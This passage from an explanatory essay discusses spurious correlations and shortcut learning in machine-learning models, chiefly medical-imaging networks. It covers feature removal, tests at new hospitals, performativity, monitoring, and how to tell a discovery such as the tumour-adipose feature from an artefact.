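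Kelly and colleagues suspect that the large models have overfitted, but a better classifier may need to see less of an object to recognise it. They cite earlier work in which such pixel sets almost always overlapped the object, unlike many of Carter's ImageNet fragments. Kelly and colleagues required only that the answer stay the same, at any level of confidence, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with Carter's. Wrong answers rested on smaller sets than right ones in Carter's study but on slightly larger ones in Kelly's, so a small set isn't a dependable sign of a mistake.

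*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) also finds small sets of pixels that are sufficient for an answer, in models of different designs. It warns that the same information may exist elsewhere in the picture, so a sufficient set may not be necessary. Measuring what a model loses without a feature requires removing that feature.

For models that answer questions about images, researchers can remove the entire image. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that, for every combination of model and benchmark tested, frontier models' accuracy without the images was more than half their accuracy with them. Guessing explains some of this where the questions are multiple-choice. On the 522 tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model scored 53.6% with the images and only 6.6% without them. How well a current model can do without the images therefore depends a great deal on how the questions are written.

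*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models on 124 types of spurious correlation, and the best scored 37.1%. The researchers built the test from mistakes made by GPT-4o, so the score is weak evidence of how models perform on ordinary questions. Additional training on examples that emphasised such correlations raised performance to 78.4%, including on types the training hadn't covered.

### What it costs to remove a feature

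Removing a rejected feature might seem harmless if it adds no information to the other features. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that it can still lower accuracy. In one of their examples, three acceptable features determine both the outcome y and the rejected feature s:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The three z values determine s, so s adds no information. But the model has only one training case, with z = (1, 0, 0), s = 1 and y = 2. Many formulas fit this case, and Khani and Liang assume training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, because some common training methods behave this way.

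Without s, the model has to give z₁ a weight of 2, so it predicts 2z₁ and its sum of squared weights is 4. With s, it can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum to 2. It then predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The training case contained no information about z₂ or z₃, and using s happens to give the right weight for z₂ and the wrong sign for z₃.

Imagine that everyone in group A has z = (1, 1, 0) and everyone in group B has z = (1, 0, 1):

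| Group | Correct answer | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Removing s makes the predictions worse for A and better for B. If A is 80% of the cases, removing s raises the average squared error from 3.2 (0.2 × 16) to 4. A developer who looked only at the average would keep s, and group B would still get predictions that are off by 4.

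Khani and Liang also prove that removing s can either raise or lower the error even when the data is balanced so that s and y are unrelated in both the training and test sets. Removing one rejected feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. In an example with two such features, dropping one raised the weight of the other from 2/3 to 1.

They found similar effects in real data. They trained two networks on 1,000 labelled photographs from CelebA to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. One network received only the photograph, and the other also received information on whether the person wore earrings.

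| People in the photographs | Share of cases | Accuracy with the earring note | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

The note adds one percentage point overall, but it makes the network wrong two times out of three for people who wear earrings without lipstick.

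In a third experiment, on detecting toxic comments, removing words that refer to groups of people lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing the word "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points for the toxic ones and rose by 19 for the harmless ones. Some of the lost accuracy may not be worth having, because a model could be marked correct for reproducing the annotators' prejudice. Khani and Liang noticed that the annotators had labelled a comment of the form "username is gay" as toxic.

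The accuracy lost by removing a feature isn't always fixed, either. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the loss shrank as the training set grew. With CelebA, Khani and Liang used the network that had the earring note to label 50,000 more photographs, then used those labels and the original ones to train a network that didn't have the note. The new network was 83.2% accurate, recovering most of the lost percentage point, and it got 58.7% of the earrings-only cases right. However, this method trains the new model to imitate the old one, so someone who objects to the old model's decisions, and not just to the feature behind them, should check whether the new model makes the same ones.

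### How to measure the contribution

A developer can compare a model with and without the feature in four steps:

1. **Test the model with the feature.** Also record what guessing would score and what the feature would score by itself, as Zech and colleagues did with the hospital rule.
2. **Train a replacement without the feature and test it on the same cases.** Train each version several times, because results vary from one run to the next. Khani and Liang repeated each experiment 50 times.
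3. **Compare the two models on cases where the feature and the label disagree.** For the lipstick networks, these are people with only earrings or only lipstick. For the pneumonia network, they are NIH patients with pneumonia and Mount Sinai patients without it.
4. **Report every result by group, with the number of cases.**

Step 2 calls for a new model because hiding the feature from the old one measures how much that model depends on the feature, not how much accuracy the developer would lose by replacing it. Khani and Liang also counted a photograph as correct only if the network gave the right answer whether the note reported earrings or not. By this measure, the network's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 66.7%, which shows that it relied heavily on the note. Yet a network trained without the note was only one point less accurate than the original.

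The lipstick results also show why steps 3 and 4 are both necessary. When feature and label agree, the network with the note is right about 88% of the time, and when they disagree it is right about 75% of the time. The network without the note is right about 82% of the time in both situations, but its errors are still related to earrings. It wrongly reports lipstick for 41% of the people who wear only earrings, compared with 18% of those who wear neither. Removing the note doesn't remove the earrings from the photographs, and people who wear earrings may also share other traits that the network associates with lipstick.

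The same is true of the hospital in the X-rays. Developers can instead try to make such a feature useless for prediction, as Zech and colleagues did by equalising the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals. The resulting drop in AUC at those hospitals roughly measures how much the feature contributed, although the networks also trained on different sets of patients.

Groups in which the feature and label disagree are often small, which makes their results uncertain. If the lipstick test used 1,000 photographs, about 34 would show earrings without lipstick, and an accuracy of 59% on them would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. With 10,000 photographs, the margin would be about 5 points. If the developer can't find enough of these cases, they should report the shortage instead of averaging the cases in with the rest.

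If the replacement does equally well in every group, the developer can drop the feature without settling the argument about it. If it does worse, the difference measures how useful the feature was on the test cases. It doesn't show whether people wearing earrings will also tend to wear lipstick in photographs from another country or decade, just as a feature that helps at two hospitals may not help at a third. It also can't determine whether one point of average accuracy is worth losing 26 points for people who wear only earrings, or whether the law allows the feature.

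## Testing whether the feature will hold where the model is used

A feature that raises a model's test score can still fail once people use the model. The new setting may differ from the one the training data came from, people's decisions may change the outcome the model predicts, or the feature may only repeat what the user already knows. More test data from the same source won't reveal any of these problems.

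### A new hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many of these teams had taken their positive and negative images from separate collections, as in Vandenburgh's example, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly.

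They built a similar dataset by combining 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, with the pre-pandemic NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used. They built a second dataset with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer such differences. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

On new images from their own datasets, the two sets of networks reached AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each set on the other's dataset, the AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70. Since guessing scores 0.5, the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. Collecting all the images in one region had not prevented this loss.

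The drop could have occurred because the Spanish X-rays were harder to classify. X-rays in scientific papers tend to show the disease clearly, while some Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps normal-looking lungs. To check this, the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. They also swapped the markers labeling left and right between a positive and a negative X-ray. The odds of COVID-19 that the network gave the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about even, and only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches raised them more.

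A good score at a new hospital wouldn't have ruled out shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from either dataset. If COVID-19 is more common in men at both hospitals, a network can gain accuracy at both by recognising men. A test at another hospital can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut works differently there.

These networks probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

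### A decision that changes the outcome

Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe an American project from the mid-1990s in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One of the systems produced rules that people could read, including one that assigned pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients.

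The correlation was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Data from other hospitals that treated asthma patients the same way would have confirmed the rule.

Using the rule to decide who should be admitted was dangerous because the records contained P(death | asthma, usual treatment), but the doctor needed P(death | asthma, treatment at home). Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% die without it. A model that predicts a 5% risk is accurate only while these patients keep getting intensive care. If hospitals act on the prediction and send 1,000 of them home, 200 die instead of 50. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan call a distribution shift that people cause by using a model "performativity".

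On one of the project's datasets, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. The project's members still chose logistic regression for patients. They could correct what a network had learned about asthma, for example by retraining it without that feature, but they couldn't tell which other dangerous patterns it had learned. If pregnant women had also received more intensive care, for instance, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home.

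Caruana and colleagues later used 9,847 of the project's patients to train a model that shows each feature's effect on risk in a separate graph. On another 4,352 patients, it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843). Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had missed. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more intensive care. An expert can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. This correction may lower the model's test score, because the asthma patients in the test set also received intensive care, but a lower score on those patients is no reason to undo it.

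### Information the user already has

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. One network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Other networks could identify from the image the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Most of these details were related to whether the patient had a fracture, because staff handle a patient differently when they suspect one.

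To find out how much the fracture network depended on such details, the researchers paired each X-ray that showed a fracture with a similar one that didn't. They did this several times, matching on more variables each time:

| Variables matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (random pairs) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
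| Patient variables and hospital variables, including scanner and order priority | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the network did no better than guessing (the margin of error ran from 0.46 to 0.58). Matching only on age and sex, a common precaution, would not have revealed this.

A radiologist already knows about the fall and the priority order, and may count them twice by also relying on the network's score. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a fracture before anyone considers her fall. The fall triples the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a 25% chance. If the network's score is high only because her order was urgent after the fall, and the radiologist triples the odds again, he gets 9:9, or 50%.

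Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who treats the network's score and the patient's details as independent evidence. The simulated doctor reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on both the images and the details. So the double counting lowered performance, though the doctor still did better than with the details alone (0.79). The researchers add that double counting wouldn't matter for a system that works without a doctor, since nobody would count the evidence again.

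An Australian fracture detector by Gale and colleagues, however, scored 0.99 on both random and matched patients. Its developers had twice as many training images, cropped each one to the hip joint and kept far more detail. Badgeley's team had fewer variables to match on in the Australian data, but a network that scores 0.99 on matched patients can't depend much on the variables they did match.

### How often the correlation can break

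A developer may reply that a feature which sometimes fails is still worth using if it helps often enough. An invented example shows how often is enough. One model uses only accepted features and is right in 85% of cases everywhere. Another uses a rejected feature and is right in 95% of cases where the correlation holds, but in only 50% where it breaks. If the correlation breaks for a share p of all cases, the second model's average accuracy is

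0.95(1 − p) + 0.50p = 0.95 − 0.45p.

The other model's expected accuracy is higher than 0.85 only if p, the probability that the correlation breaks, is less than 0.10/0.45, or about 22%. In general, the limit is (b − a)/(b − c), where a is the accuracy of the model with accepted features (here 0.85), and b and c are the other model's accuracy where the correlation holds (0.95) and where it breaks (0.50). If the correlation reverses instead of disappearing, c might be 0.20, and the limit falls to about 13%.

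p is hard to estimate. A developer who has tested only at the training hospitals knows little about how the model will do elsewhere, like Hausman's buyer, who has driven the used car for only half an hour. Even if the correlation held at five new hospitals, it could still break at up to 45% of hospitals, at 95% confidence. The developer would need 12 hospitals without a break to bring that figure down to about 22%. Both figures assume that the hospitals are similar in size and chosen at random, but hospitals that volunteer for tests may not be typical.

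### Errors that fall on the same people

Suppose the second model is used at ten hospitals with 1,000 patients each, and the correlation breaks at two of them. The model makes 1,400 errors, 100 fewer than the model with accepted features. But 1,000 of those errors happen at the two hospitals, where its output is no better than a coin toss. The other model makes 150 errors at every hospital. Patients at the two hospitals gain nothing from the lower total, and they may have no other hospital nearby.

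*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation. The researchers ran a commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three types of device. The program scores each mammogram for signs of cancer, and the researchers chose a single threshold above which it would flag the image. At that threshold, the program would have found 4.81 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.07 for the screening radiologists, a difference that was not statistically significant.

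The program missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on images from the Philips device, compared with 4 of 82 on images from the other two devices. The miss rate was higher on Philips images because the program gave them much lower scores. Setting a separate threshold for each device reduced the Philips misses to 8. The researchers still considered the performance on that device poor and suggested that clinics may have to stop using AI on some devices.

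Errors like these are easy to overlook. A woman whose cancer the program misses gets the same reassuring result as a healthy woman, and she may not be tested further until she has symptoms.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, looked for warning signs of such errors. They trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. At NIH, one network flagged 42% of the X-rays with oedema, which is fluid in the lungs. At Stanford, with the same threshold, it flagged about 1 of 121 such X-rays. It still ranked patients with oedema above most others (AUC over 0.82), but nearly all the patients with oedema now scored below the threshold.

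The researchers also checked whether heatmaps could identify the networks' errors. They combined each network's confidence with a measure of how closely the heatmap focused on the chest, but this never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011 compared with confidence alone. Confidence was the better guide, but only a moderate one, with AUCs of about 0.61 to 0.69 for findings the networks flagged. A doctor at a new hospital therefore has little reason to be reassured by a sensible heatmap.

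### Results from other recent tests

In most recent studies, imaging models do worse on outside data, though the size of the drop varies. All six models in the 2025 review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* did slightly worse. The drop was larger in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, also from 2025, where the AUC for predicting malignancy fell by an average of 0.12. The model designed to be interpretable lost accuracy along with the others in that study.

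Some models, however, do as well or better on outside data. In Chapagai's study, one network's average AUC rose from 0.829 on the NIH data to 0.893 on data from Hanoi, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from reports. The 2026 review *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* found three studies that tested models for this eye cancer on outside data, and the models generally did as well as before or better.

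Published results may also be too favourable. According to *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 18.8% of studies tested their models on outside data, and teams with stronger models may have been more willing to do so.

Thresholds seem to fail more often than rankings, and they can fail in either direction. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that chest X-ray models usually caught most sick patients at a new hospital but flagged more healthy ones, whereas Chapagai's network missed nearly all the oedema at Stanford. A buyer should ask for the results at the threshold the hospital will use, as well as the AUC.

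None of these drops proves that a model used a rejected feature, and neither does the pneumonia network's result in Indiana, so the test has to target the feature itself.

### Testing the feature before use

The first step is to list what produces the correlation. Clinicians can often name the causes. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend involving clinicians.

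Software can suggest other features to check. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023), Müller, Roschmann and colleagues trained a network to summarise each image in 10 or 32 numbers and reconstruct the image from them. They picked out the numbers that differed most between categories, then redrew images with one of those numbers changed so that a person could see what it represented. In DeGrave's COVID-19 data, one of the numbers that differed most represented the patient's position. The method finds correlations in a dataset, so somebody still has to check whether the model uses them.

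A label like "hospital" is too vague for this list because it covers several things that can change separately. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a study of brain scans, points out that "site" includes the scanner, its settings and the people each centre recruited. A hospital can, for example, replace its scanner in a week while its patients stay the same.

The next step is to ask who or what could change each cause. Administrators buy scanners, doctors change their habits, and the model itself may affect who gets treated. In Caruana's data, patients without a blood urea measurement had a lower risk of dying, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. If a hospital started testing everyone, that clue would disappear.

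| Correlation | What produces it | What could change it | Where to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker style and COVID-19 | Sick and healthy patients come from different collections | Using the model in a hospital where everyone gets the same markers | A hospital that supplied both sick and healthy patients |
| Asthma and survival | Doctors send asthma patients to intensive care | Using the model to decide who gets that care | Places where similar asthma patients received less care, if records exist |
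| Scanner, order priority and hip fracture | Staff treat suspected fractures differently | A new scanner or new rules for urgent orders | Patients with and without fractures who match on these variables |

The next step is to test the model where the correlation is absent, weaker or reversed. One hospital that uses portable scanners for everybody provides more evidence about that feature than ten hospitals that all send their sickest patients to portable scanners. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) treats each scanner in turn as unseen and reports separately how well the thresholds and the rankings carry over. If no suitable site exists, a developer can build a matched test set as Badgeley's team did, although matching left them only 411 of their 5,970 test images.

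For asthma, even this may be impossible, because doctors can't ethically withhold intensive care to see what happens. If so, the developer has to use medical knowledge to correct the model, or not use it for the decision.

Results should be reported separately for each site and device, because a pooled average would hide a failure like the one on the Philips device.

### Monitoring the correlation in use

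A correlation that holds when the model is installed can break later, so somebody has to keep checking it. Some changes that could break it happen on a known date, such as the replacement of a slide scanner. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology*, from 2026, treats switching to a new model of scanner as a major change that calls for a full new validation, and replacing a scanner with another of the same model as a smaller change. It also suggests running some slides through both the old and new systems and comparing the outputs.

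Other changes are gradual. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 trial at two NHS trusts, tracked incoming chest X-rays, the outputs of two commercial programs, and how often people agreed with those outputs. These signals are useful because they don't require a confirmed diagnosis, but they are indirect. Over three months, agreement rose at one trust and stayed stable at the other. A rise can mean that the program has improved or that radiologists have begun to defer to it, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

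The direct check is to compare the feature with the confirmed outcome. Suppose 40% of patients with the feature had the disease during testing. Each month the hospital confirms the diagnosis of 100 randomly chosen patients with the feature, and one month only 25 have the disease. If the true rate were still 40%, a result that low would occur less than once in 500 months, so the correlation has almost certainly weakened. The hospital should do the same for patients without the feature, because the feature stops being informative if the disease becomes equally common in both groups.

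The sample has to include patients the model cleared. If only flagged patients get further tests, the hospital will find false alarms but not missed cases. The hospital should also decide beforehand which result will make it suspend the model, since staff who have come to depend on the model may find reasons to delay.

Monitoring becomes harder once the model affects treatment. If it correctly identifies a patient as likely to die and intensive care saves her, the record shows a high-risk prediction followed by survival, which looks like an error. A model retrained on such records could classify patients like her as safe to send home, as happened with asthma patients. The hospital therefore needs to record what treatment each patient received and whether the model's output influenced it.

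## Telling a discovery from an artefact

A feature can predict disease reliably at every hospital even though no doctor recognises it, like the hypothetical lung texture that indicates pneumonia. It may be a sign of disease that doctors haven't learned to see, or an artefact of the scanner, the data collection or the network, so they risk a mistake whether they reject it or rely on it.

### Patterns that come from the instrument

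Researchers argued about whether the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues had found in photographs were real or just noise. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) added that some of them might be artefacts, which he describes as systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. One example is lens flare, the bright circles in a photograph taken towards the sun. The same lens will produce the circles again, so they aren't noise, but they aren't objects in the sky either.

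Artefacts can be good predictors. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. A listener who has never heard of the Doppler effect will wrongly conclude that it did. Weather forecasters use the same effect to estimate how fast rain is approaching.

Whether an artefact does harm can depend on the purpose. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding smooth waves together. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. In a heartbeat recording, the overshoot marks when the jump happens, which could help someone measure the heart rate. But someone who used the voltage from the same curve to set a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

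Other patterns are real even though people can't see them. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor while most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to a birdwatcher may be striking to another bird. Buckner thinks some patterns that networks find could be like this.

He uses a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to ask whether unfamiliarity is a reason to reject a feature. Call a thing "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "emeralds are grue" just as well as "emeralds are green". But the two claims predict different colours for emeralds after that date. Goodman looked for a principled reason to prefer "green" and concluded that people prefer it only because they have always used the word.

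The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped which similarities people notice, because noticing them helped their ancestors survive. That is some reason to trust familiar features. But as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* points out, it doesn't show that unfamiliar ones are useless, and Quine himself expected mature sciences to drop everyday similarities in favour of whatever worked. (Nobody's ancestors had to read an X-ray.)

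Buckner would therefore sort features by asking whether they predict reliably, whether people can understand them and, if people can't, whether they are artefacts or patterns in the world. Testing on new data can settle the first question but not the last, because artefacts can predict reliably too.

He suggests answering the last question by training networks of several different designs on the same data. If only one design finds the pattern, the pattern probably comes from that design. Researchers traced a checkerboard pattern in computer-generated images to a setting in the networks that produced them, and could then reduce it. Comparing designs works less well for artefacts of data collection. Ten networks of different designs trained on the pneumonia X-rays could all learn to use the metal tokens, and their agreement would only show that the tokens are in the X-rays.

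Photographers recognise lens flare because they know what lenses do to light. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that scientists lack this kind of knowledge about neural networks. People understand the physical process by which a mercury thermometer works, but scientists don't yet know under which conditions a network will do well on new data, so they need some other way to find out where a pattern comes from.

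### Evidence that connects the model to the world

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can learn about the world from a network without understanding its inner workings in detail. She sees the main obstacle as "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it models. She compares three networks that are about equally opaque.

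One network recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. If the network found a new visual pattern in moles, the pattern could plausibly be a sign of cancer, and dermatologists could investigate it.

The second is Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It raised accuracy by 15%, but it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so being tested was weak evidence of having it. If so, the network's success with other diseases may have come partly from doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan thinks its correlations are worth studying but don't yet explain why anyone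 falls ill.

The third network guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it reached an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and face shape. But they noted that many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan adds that other research counts against the theory.

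Sullivan's comparison makes a good case that opacity isn't the only obstacle, or even the main one. But the dating-site example also shows why researchers need to know something about the model, because the supposed link to hormones looked weak once people knew that the network responded to grooming. Sullivan agrees that researchers need a rough idea of which features a model uses, from heatmaps for example. They don't have even that when the feature is a texture nobody has described, and they can't study how it relates to pneumonia until they can say which texture they mean.

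### Tumour cells beside fat

Researchers have traced one unfamiliar feature most of the way from a network's output to something a doctor can look for through a microscope. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on slides of tumour tissue from patients in Graz, Austria, to predict who would die of the cancer. They didn't specify which features it should use. All the patients had stage II or III cancer, where it can be hard to decide who needs chemotherapy and how much. For survival at five years, the network reached AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69 on two groups of patients it hadn't trained on (1,239 and 738 people).

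Nine facts that doctors already record, including the patient's age and how deep the tumour has grown, accounted for only 18% of the variation in the network's scores. To find out what else it was using, the researchers had another network sort small squares of the slides into 200 groups by how similar they looked. They then measured how much of each patient's tumour belonged to each group. These 200 amounts accounted for 73% of the variation in the scores in one set of patients and 80% in the other.

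The survival network gave one group of squares an average risk score of 2.76, while the next highest group averaged 0.97. Three pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, looked at examples from the top group and described small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The researchers named this the tumour-adipose feature.

The same procedure also turned up a likely artefact. One of the ten groups that the researchers selected as most informative consisted of out-of-focus squares, and it was associated with lower risk scores. Blur comes from making or scanning the slide. These squares also showed mostly low-grade tumour, which would be a good reason for a low score, so the blur may have been incidental. But someone had to look at the squares to notice the blur, because the statistics did not set this group apart from the others.

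Next, the researchers checked whether people could learn the feature. Five people sorted 200 squares, half of which showed it, and got between 87.0% and 95.5% right. The three who weren't pathologists did slightly better than the two who were, so the feature seems easy to learn.

Fat lies beyond the muscle of the bowel wall, so tumour cells beside fat might just be a sign that the tumour had grown deep, which doctors already knew was dangerous. The researchers therefore looked only at patients whose tumours had reached the same depth category, and the feature still predicted survival. They couldn't rule out differences in treatment as an explanation, and every patient came from one institution.

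### Testing the feature on other patients

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested the feature at a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied examples of it, then examined slides from 258 patients under an ordinary microscope without knowing the patients' outcomes. They recorded whether the feature was absent, in one place, in several places or widespread.

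The results are hazard ratios, which compare death rates. A ratio of 2 means that patients with the feature were dying at twice the rate of patients without it. The ratios are adjusted for the stage of the cancer.

| Extent of the feature | Patients | Hazard ratio for death | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 138 | 1 | – |
| In one place | 26 | 0.91 | 0.46–1.78 |
| In several places | 31 | 1.00 | 0.55–1.84 |
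| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 | 1.23–2.85 |

Only the widespread form was clearly associated with a higher death rate, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, tumour grade and several other factors (1.79). Their planned comparison combined the "several places" and "widespread" categories, which gave 1.55.

The evidence is weaker for deaths from the cancer itself, which the original network had learned to predict, as there were only 36 of them. The planned comparison gave a ratio of 1.86 (margin of error 0.95 to 3.62), which could have been due to chance. For the widespread form alone, the ratio was 2.29 (1.09 to 4.70).

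The two pathologists agreed in 90% of cases on whether the feature was widespread. Because it was usually not widespread, they would have agreed in about 68% of cases by chance. Kappa, the proportion of possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, was therefore (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. For tumour growth into blood and lymph vessels, an established warning sign, L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappa values of only 0.23 to 0.28 on ordinary slides.

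The patients in Monza and some of the researchers were new, but several Google researchers worked on both studies, and Google paid for part of the second. More hospitals and pathologists would make the result more convincing.

Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) described this as the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The feature was not entirely new, because pathologists had independently noticed, by eye, that patients did worse when tumour cells at the tumour's edge directly touched fat cells. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared the two features. Direct contact appeared in 66.9% of 175 published squares that showed the network's feature, including all 25 of the most typical ones, and in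 none of the 125 squares without it.

This overlap makes the discovery less original but more believable, because pathologists who had found nearly the same thing with a microscope can't have been misled by a quirk of Google's network. The comparison may also have made the feature more precise. Of 138 tumours without direct contact with fat, 45 had tumour cells close to it, and those patients' survival wasn't significantly worse than that of the rest. Direct contact may therefore be what matters, and the network may have found a less precise version of it. But the group was small, and its overall survival did tend to be worse.

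Other networks have given similar results. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* found that the feature most strongly linked to spread into the lymph nodes was a mixture of fat and inflammatory cells with occasional tumour cells. In *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a separate survival model in over 4,000 patients from Germany, Australia and the United States. In a subset of 349 patients, tumours in direct contact with fat had 8.44 times the odds of a high-risk rating, after allowing for tumour depth and spread to lymph nodes.

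Nobody has established why contact with fat is dangerous. Reitsam and Grosser's team found that two genes involved in handling fat, FABP4 and CD36, were more active in tumours with the feature. This is consistent with fat cells helping the tumour grow, but it is another correlation, and the 2026 study still lists the mechanism as an open question.

### Knee pain, beans and beer

Doctors grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays, and at the same grade, Black patients tend to report more pain than other patients. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, some people wondered whether the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress. Jure Leskovec of Stanford and colleagues at several universities thought the grading might be missing something. They trained a network to predict patients' reported pain instead of the radiologist's grade.

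Researchers reported in a 2021 paper that the standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. If the average gap were 10 points on a pain scale, comparing patients with the same grade would leave a gap of about 9 points, and comparing patients with the same prediction would leave about 6. The researchers concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from the knee. This matters to patients because the grades influence who gets a knee replacement.

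The 43% alone can't answer the question "definitively", which Stanford HAI wrote was the team's aim. A network that ignored the joint, recognised the patient's race from the image and predicted more pain for Black patients would make the gap disappear completely, because comparing patients with the same prediction would mean comparing patients of the same race. Such a network is plausible, since DeGrave's networks could recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray.

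The team also found that networks trained without Black patients did less to close the gap. Those networks may not have learned to detect signs of damage that are more common in Black patients' knees. But they also couldn't have learned to connect race with pain, so this result fits both explanations. A better test is whether the predictions track pain among Black patients alone, and among patients from a single clinic.

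Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research*, used the same public collection of knee X-rays to train networks to predict whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer. The results were implausible, with an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The researchers traced them to information unrelated to diet, such as differences between clinics and X-ray equipment. Blocking one of these clues didn't solve the problem, because the network could learn another instead.

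The beer network scored 0.73, higher than the 0.70 of the network that led to the tumour-adipose feature. No one can tell from scores like these which of the two has detected something in the body.

### Teaching a concept to chess grandmasters

Experts can sometimes learn from a model even when nobody can put the lesson into words. AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its internal calculations for concepts missing from records of human games, and kept only those that another network could learn from examples.

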